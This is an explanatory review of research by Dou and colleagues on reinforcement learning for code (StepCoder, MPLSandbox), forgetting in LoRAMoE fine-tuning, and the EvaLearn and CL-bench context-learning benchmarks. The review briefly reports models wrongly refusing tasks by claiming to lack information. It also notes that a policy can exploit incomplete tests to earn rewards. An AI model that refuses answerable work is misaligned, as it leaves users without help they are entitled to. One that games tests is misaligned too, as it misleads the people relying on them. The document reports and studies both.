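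The results address only one of the two objections in *DeepSeekMath*. They suggest that developers can train a more useful value model despite sparse rewards, but an accuracy gain does not show that a second large model is worth the extra computing resources. An ordinary value model is not enough, since PPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen3-8B. The case for VRPO is strongest where a learned reward model makes many mistakes, and weaker where a program can check the answer exactly. Dou has also worked on improving GRPO as third author of RLPgR, a 2026 method that keeps GRPO's shared advantage but scales it differently for each reasoning step.

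### StepCoder

For code, a compiler and tests can supply the reward. *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a scale from earlier work: 1 if a program passes every test, −0.3 if it fails any test, −0.6 if it crashes and −1 if it does not compile. Dou and Yan Liu share first authorship.

This reward does not depend on human taste, but it arrives only after the whole program is finished. Suppose the task is to calculate a delivery fee of 5, or 8 for parcels over 10 kg, and to double it for express delivery. One solution is:

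```
def fee(weight, express):
    cost = 5
    if weight > 10:
        cost = 8
    if express:
        cost = cost * 2
    return cost
```

A model that gets each of two conditions right one time in five will get both right one time in 25. With five conditions, it would succeed about once in 3,000 attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward of 1.

StepCoder's curriculum therefore begins near the end of a known solution. The policy first receives the task and the first four lines, and writes the rest from "if express" onwards. When enough of its completions pass, the starting point moves back to "if weight > 10", and eventually the policy receives only the task. The loss excludes the lines it receives. For longer programs, the starting point moves back several conditions at a time, so a solution with nine conditions has three stages. Researchers had already used similar reverse curricula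 in games and robotics, but StepCoder introduced placing the starting points at a program's conditional statements.

StepCoder's other component deals with code that the tests never run. Suppose the policy mistakenly writes "cost = 80" on a line that runs only for heavier parcels, and the only test is a 4 kg parcel with standard delivery. The program returns 5 and earns the full reward, so ordinary PPO could make the mistake more likely. StepCoder masks the lines that did not run, leaving them out of the policy's loss. The mistake is then neither rewarded nor penalized, and only a test with a heavier parcel would expose it. In one real example in the paper, a test ran only 75% of the reference solution.

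The team also built APPS+, a cleaned version of the APPS collection of programming problems. They removed problems with faulty code or missing tests, solutions or libraries, and corrected some expected outputs by hand. Each of the 7,456 remaining problems has a description, a reference solution and, on average, about three tests. Just over half are at job-interview level, and 586 are at competition level.

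All the models in the next table started from DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, which has 6.7 billion parameters. The figures are the percentages of problems each model solved on the first attempt. HumanEval and MBPP are two other sets of Python problems, which the team did not use for training.

| Training | APPS+ | APPS+ competition level | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 3.6 | 78.0 | 64.2 |
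| SFT on APPS+ | 29.8 | 6.4 | 55.5 | 54.8 |
| PPO | 31.7 | 5.0 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| StepCoder | 36.1 | 8.6 | 78.7 | 67.0 |

These were good results for a small model in early 2024. The best earlier reinforcement learning method in the comparison, RLTF, reached 32.7% on APPS+. The gain on HumanEval was one problem out of 164, so the evidence that StepCoder helps on unfamiliar problems comes mainly from MBPP. In the ablations, masking alone reached 34.6% on APPS+ and the curriculum alone 35.5%. Each clearly improved on PPO, but combining them added fairly little.

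### Errors in generated code

Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, sorted 5,072 errors from seven models into 12 categories under three headings: syntax errors, crashes, and functional errors, in which the program runs but gives a wrong result. On APPS+, 37% to 69% of all answers had functional errors, depending on the model, and fewer than 5% had syntax errors. Most functional errors came from misunderstanding the task or from faulty logic. On 140 tasks taken from recent GitHub projects, programs from six of the seven models crashed more often than on APPS+, often because they handled a function's inputs wrongly. The team also had models criticise and rewrite their failed programs, using error messages and the list of categories. GPT-4 repaired 35 of 120 failed programs in two rounds. That is 29.2% of the failed programs, though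 the paper describes it as a 29.2% increase in the passing rate.

### MPLSandbox

Training of this kind requires running large amounts of untested code, which may loop forever, use up memory or damage files. *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes MPLSandbox, a tool that runs such code in eight languages: Python, Java, C/C++, C#, Bash, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. A user submits a problem, a program and tests. The tool identifies the language if necessary and runs the program in a separate container with limits on time, memory and the number of processes.

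The tool returns the compiler's messages, the test results, and up to five kinds of analysis. These cover the program's structure, poor style or needless complexity, likely bugs and security flaws, how much of the code the tests reach, and how efficiently it runs. The team used the compiler and test results as the reward for PPO and reported improvements over the starting model. When GPT-4o received the compiler's feedback and tried again, its success rate rose by 2.7 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the language. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company with several employees among the authors, has used the tool for large-scale training.

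*FullStack Bench* (2024), which introduced the competing tool SandboxFusion, credits MPLSandbox with rich feedback but describes it as harder to set up. MPLSandbox needs a server and eight language workers, while SandboxFusion needs one software image. A more serious and specific criticism, though also from a competitor, is that programs running in the same MPLSandbox container can interfere with one another, which could corrupt the rewards.

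### What later training methods kept and replaced

Rewards based on a checkable result remain in use, although StepCoder took that idea from earlier work. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits several of StepCoder's other choices in its recipe for mathematics, which is based on DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The recipe has no value model, rewards only correctness, without intermediate grades such as −0.3 and −0.6, and drops the KL penalty to encourage exploration. The penalty was important in the 2023 experiments probably because they used a learned reward model. An exact check does not become less reliable as the policy changes, though a policy can still exploit incomplete tests.

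DAPO's loss also covers every token in an answer, with no equivalent of StepCoder's mask. The reverse curriculum did spread within the Fudan group. A February 2024 paper listed on dblp, with Zhiheng Xi as first author and Dou among the co-authors, applies one to reasoning. DAPO instead skips any question on which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. This saves effort, but the policy learns nothing from a problem it never solves. With StepCoder, the policy could still learn from such a problem by starting close to the end of a solution, provided that someone had already written one.

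## Teaching models new material by fine-tuning and from context

Developers can teach a model new material by fine-tuning it, which changes its weights, or by putting the material in the prompt, which doesn't. In 2023 Dou worked on the risk that fine-tuning on new tasks damages what a model learned in pre-training. The later benchmarks test how well models learn from the prompt.

### Forgetting during fine-tuning

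In *LoRAMoE* (2023), joint first authors Dou and Enyu Zhou and their colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on up to five million examples of seven types of task, including translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. Scores on most tasks rose and then levelled off, but scores on closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory, fell as the team added data. With ten million examples and more types of task, the model's score on the trivia test TriviaQA fell from 52.2 to 30.9, while its score for writing database queries rose from 56 to 96.2.

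A drop like this could mean that the model has lost the facts, or only that it no longer answers such questions in the right way. To find out which, the team first fine-tuned the original model on closed-book questions alone. Most of the improvement came from roughly the first 1% of the 250,000 examples, which suggests that the training taught the model how to answer and that the facts came from pre-training.

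They then trained another copy on about three million examples of other tasks, followed by the closed-book questions. On TriviaQA questions with no overlap with the training data, this copy scored 13.7, compared with 33.5 for the original model and 36.2 for the copy trained only on closed-book questions. The last round of training should have restored the right way of answering, so the low score suggests that the model lost knowledge. The team calls the loss irreversible, but one failed attempt to restore one model is limited evidence for that.

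### LoRA experts and the router

LoRAMoE builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, so that an input x produces the output:

o = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

The rank r sets how thin the matrices A and B are, and α is a fixed scaling factor. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With r = 4, training changes only the 32,768 weights in A and B, 0.2% as many.

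LoRAMoE adds several such pairs, called experts, and a small router network that decides how much each one contributes:

o = W₀x + (α/r) Σᵢ ωᵢBᵢAᵢx

The router computes the weights ωᵢ from x, and they always add up to one. The team put six experts in the linear layers of each feed-forward block, the part of a transformer that processes every token separately. The trainable parameters made up 0.57% of the model.

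Without further constraints, the router soon relies on the same few experts, because those it favours early on learn faster and so attract still more weight. The usual remedy is to penalise unequal use. Dou and Zhou's team instead assigned three experts to closed-book questions and three to all other tasks, and aimed for balance only within each group. The training loss is:

L + β · variance(Z) / mean(Z), where Z = I × Q for each expert and training example

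L is the ordinary next-token loss, and Q is the total weight the router gives the expert over the example's tokens. I is 1 + δ if the expert's group matches the example's type and 1 − δ if it does not. The team set both β and δ to 0.1.

The penalty is lowest when all values of Z are equal. As printed, the formula would give the matching experts less weight, since 1.1 × 0.150 equals 0.9 × 0.183. The signs are presumably reversed, because the team's plots show the router favouring the matching experts. With the signs swapped, the penalty would push those three experts towards about 55% of the total weight, which is only a mild preference. The router uses task-type labels only during training.

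These are the scores after training on three million examples:

| Test | Before | SFT | One LoRA | LoRAMoE, no balancing | LoRAMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.2 | 51.1 | 47.8 | 55.3 | 58.1 |
| TriviaQA, no overlap | 33.5 | 21.6 | 33.4 | 38.5 | 35.4 |
| Natural Questions, no overlap | 7.8 | 7.3 | 11.6 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| HotpotQA | 11.2 | 13.4 | 10.7 | 14.4 | 16.1 |
| RACE-middle (reading) | 30.5 | 89.1 | 78.8 | 84.5 | 90.0 |
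| RTE (inference) | 52.7 | 88.1 | 77.3 | 80.9 | 87.4 |

LoRAMoE scored higher than SFT on all the closed-book tests and about the same on the other two. Freezing the original weights was not enough to produce this result, because the single LoRA also froze them and scored lower than the model before fine-tuning on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The matrices that LoRA adds still change the model's output.

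The balancing constraint had mixed results. It helped with reading, inference and the full TriviaQA test, but lowered both scores on questions that did not overlap with the training data. Some of its apparent benefit for stored knowledge may therefore come from test questions that resemble the training data. Adding experts did not always help, as the average score fell from 58.2 with six to 56.6 with eight. The team tested only the seven-billion-parameter model.

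### EvaLearn

In *EvaLearn* (2025), Dou, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models get better at a type of problem as they work through a series, without changes to their weights. The benchmark has 648 problems arranged in 182 sequences of seven, such as a series of sliding puzzles. Before each new problem, the model sees the earlier ones, its own answers and feedback from a judge. OpenAI's o3-mini had an overall accuracy of 54.3% when it solved each problem separately and 64.8% when it solved them in sequence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 28.4% to 35.6%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 55.7% to 46.4%. Five of the nine models improved, one of them by only 0.1 points, and four got worse. The team concluded that a model's ability to learn from experience is not closely tied to its initial skill. DeepSeek-R1's decline could be due to a failure to learn or to the distraction of a longer prompt, and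 the comparison cannot distinguish between them.

### CL-bench

The problems in *EvaLearn* let a model practise a skill. CL-bench, published in February 2026, tests whether a model can acquire new knowledge from the supplied text and apply it, which Dou and colleagues call context learning. They distinguish this from in-context learning, in which a few worked examples in the prompt show a model what kind of answer to give.

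CL-bench has 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 rubrics, which are yes-or-no questions that each check one requirement of an answer. Experts spent an average of about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. To make the material unfamiliar, they invented it, altered real material such as historical events or scientific definitions, or used very recent or obscure sources. The input for a task averages 10,400 tokens and can reach 65,000. About half the tasks build on the solutions to earlier ones.

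| Category | Example of the material | Tasks | Solved by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Laws and precedents of an invented country | 663 | 25.3% |
| Rule systems | A new programming language | 566 | 23.7% |
| Procedures | The manual for a new product | 471 | 23.8% |
| Discovery and simulation | Data on electrons moving in a magnetic field | 199 | 18.1% |

Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. This confirms that the tasks depend on the supplied text, but it is weaker evidence that the knowledge is new, because a context also contains ordinary details, such as the facts of a legal case or the required format of a report, that a model could not guess even if it knew the law.

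At launch, ten models solved an average of 17.2% of tasks. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2%. Giving GPT-5.1 more reasoning effort raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. There is no human score for comparison because the experts who wrote a context already know its contents, and other people may lack the background to understand it.

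All ten models did worst on discovery and simulation, which Dou and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of inferring a rule from data. GPT-5.1's results within that category complicate this explanation, because the model solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall score, but only 16.8% of those based on observational data.

The team sorted the failures into four types, and one answer could have several:

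- **Context ignored:** the answer leaves out relevant information from the text (55% to 66% of failures, depending on the model).
- **Context misused:** the answer uses the information but gets it wrong (60% to 66%).
- **Format error:** the answer breaks an explicit instruction about its form (33% to 46%).
- **Refusal:** the model declines to answer, usually because it wrongly claims to lack information (up to 3.3%).

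Higher-scoring models tended to ignore less of the context but misused it about as often as the others. In one task, the context was the manual for a fleet of delivery drones, and the user asked for an urgent delivery using a command that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly rejected the command, but its alternative plan left out the required request for airspace clearance and didn't specify the drone or the destination, so it passed two of the four rubrics.

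### All-or-nothing scoring

That answer earned no credit, because a task counts as solved only if the answer passes every rubric, and the average task has 16.6 rubrics. If a model passed each one independently 92% of the time, it would solve about 25% of such tasks, since 0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25. A model can therefore have a low solving rate even when its answers are mostly right.

In practice, passes are not independent. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), Zhong, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort passed 76.0% of rubrics and solved 22.55% of tasks. If passes were independent, a model with that pass rate would solve only about 1% of tasks. The model must therefore do everything right on some tasks and miss many requirements on others.

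Zhong and colleagues' figures do not really support their description of most failures as near misses. The average answer passed 71.9% of its rubrics, but that includes the fully correct answers, so the failed ones must have passed only about 64% on average. Only 281 answers, roughly a fifth of all failures, failed exactly one rubric.

### CL-bench Life

*CL-bench Life*, from April 2026, applies the same scoring to 405 tasks based on everyday material such as group chats, scattered notes and fitness logs. The best of ten models, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3%, and the average was 13.8%. When the team required answers to meet only 60% of the rubrics to pass, GPT-5.4's rate rose to about 77%. The appropriate threshold depends on the task, since a mostly correct plan can still be useful, but missing a change of date in a group chat could ruin it.

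GPT-5.4 did best on contexts of more than 32,000 tokens, where it solved 23.1% of tasks, so long inputs were not the main difficulty. In group chats, the most common error was misunderstanding people's roles. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly identified the person who had set up a work channel as the senior member of the team, although someone else was making the final decisions.

### An AI model as the judge

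GPT-5.1 decided whether an answer passed on both benchmarks, and on CL-bench it also judged its own answers. An AI judge could favour a familiar style or misread a rubric. For CL-bench, Dou and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 agreed with two other AI judges more than 90% of the time, and that people who checked 100 of its judgements found over 90% of them accurate.

Raw agreement is easy to achieve when most answers fail. Two judges who each passed a random 14% of answers would agree about 76% of the time. The follow-up therefore also reports Cohen's κ, which corrects for this:

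κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 93.2% of judgements, with a κ of 0.72. If both judges passed the same number of answers, these figures imply that each passed about 14% of all answers and failed nearly a quarter of those the other passed.

Judge errors therefore can't explain why models failed most tasks, but they could change the ranking of models with close scores. Agreement between judges can't reveal a mistake in a rubric, because all the judges use the same rubrics.

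### Later scores and attempts to improve them

The CL-bench launch scores come from models released in 2025, so they do not show how models from late 2026 would perform. Independent evidence on newer models is limited. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes its CL-bench results from the benchmark's public leaderboard. LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page lists only one model, MiniMax M3, which was released in 2026 and scored 20.5%. Continual Learning Bench is a different benchmark with the same abbreviation. According to Snorkel AI, it has 301 task instances in six sequences and measures whether a system improves with experience, so its scores are not comparable.

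In July 2026, Zhong and colleagues reported that they had tried to raise GPT-5.1's score with twelve existing methods. Some retrieve or reorganise parts of the context, while others make the model criticise its answer or write its own checklist. No method raised the score by more than 0.8 points over the 22.55% that GPT-5.1 achieved with a plain prompt.

This result is less certain than it looks. The paper describes runs on the full benchmark, but all twelve scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, as they would be if each method had been tested on only 300 tasks. With so few tasks, chance could hide a gain of three or four points.

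Zhong and colleagues also classified the rubrics by what they check. They found that 55.4% concern local rules about how to answer, such as a required label, order or check, while only 22.6% concern content and the rest are ambiguous. In their example, a user asks for a log of anomalies in a stream of events, and a model that notices a missing event still fails if it does not use the exact warning label prescribed in the context. About three-quarters of the local rules could not be inferred from the user's question, but nearly all could be traced to the context.

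Their own method has the model list the rules in the context, answer, check the answer against the list and repair it. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%. GPT-5.1 scored 26.09% when it listed the rules but skipped the later steps, while a list from a different task reduced its score to 19.80%. The full method needs four model calls per task, but other ways of using extra computation reached at most 24.67%.

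These results suggest that CL-bench measures careful rule-following at least as much as the learning of new facts. For 83% of the rubrics that GPT-5.1 still failed with this method, its own list already covered the requirement.

### Can learning from context avoid forgetting?

Dou and colleagues present context learning as an alternative to fine-tuning, which is expensive and can cause forgetting. If a model can learn a specialised subject from a text in its prompt, developers do not need to change its weights. This argument is sound for permanent forgetting, because the model is the same as before once the text is removed.

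CL-bench does not compare fine-tuning with learning from context. A direct test would fine-tune one copy of a model on the CL-bench contexts, give another copy the same contexts in its prompt, and test both on the new tasks and on older knowledge. The published solving rates measure only how well models do the new tasks with the contexts in their prompts. The LoRAMoE experiments show that fine-tuning can damage a model's older knowledge, but they used millions of examples of general tasks rather than a single manual or legal code. They also suggest that a different method of fine-tuning can prevent much of the damage.

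Text in the prompt can also interfere with existing skills while it is there. DeepSeek-R1's lower accuracy in *EvaLearn* may be an example, though removing the earlier problems would undo the effect. A model that learns from context also needs the material again in every new conversation. Dou and colleagues' first proposed remedy for low CL-bench scores is to train models on contexts that contain unfamiliar knowledge. That would change the weights, so developers would again have to check for forgetting.
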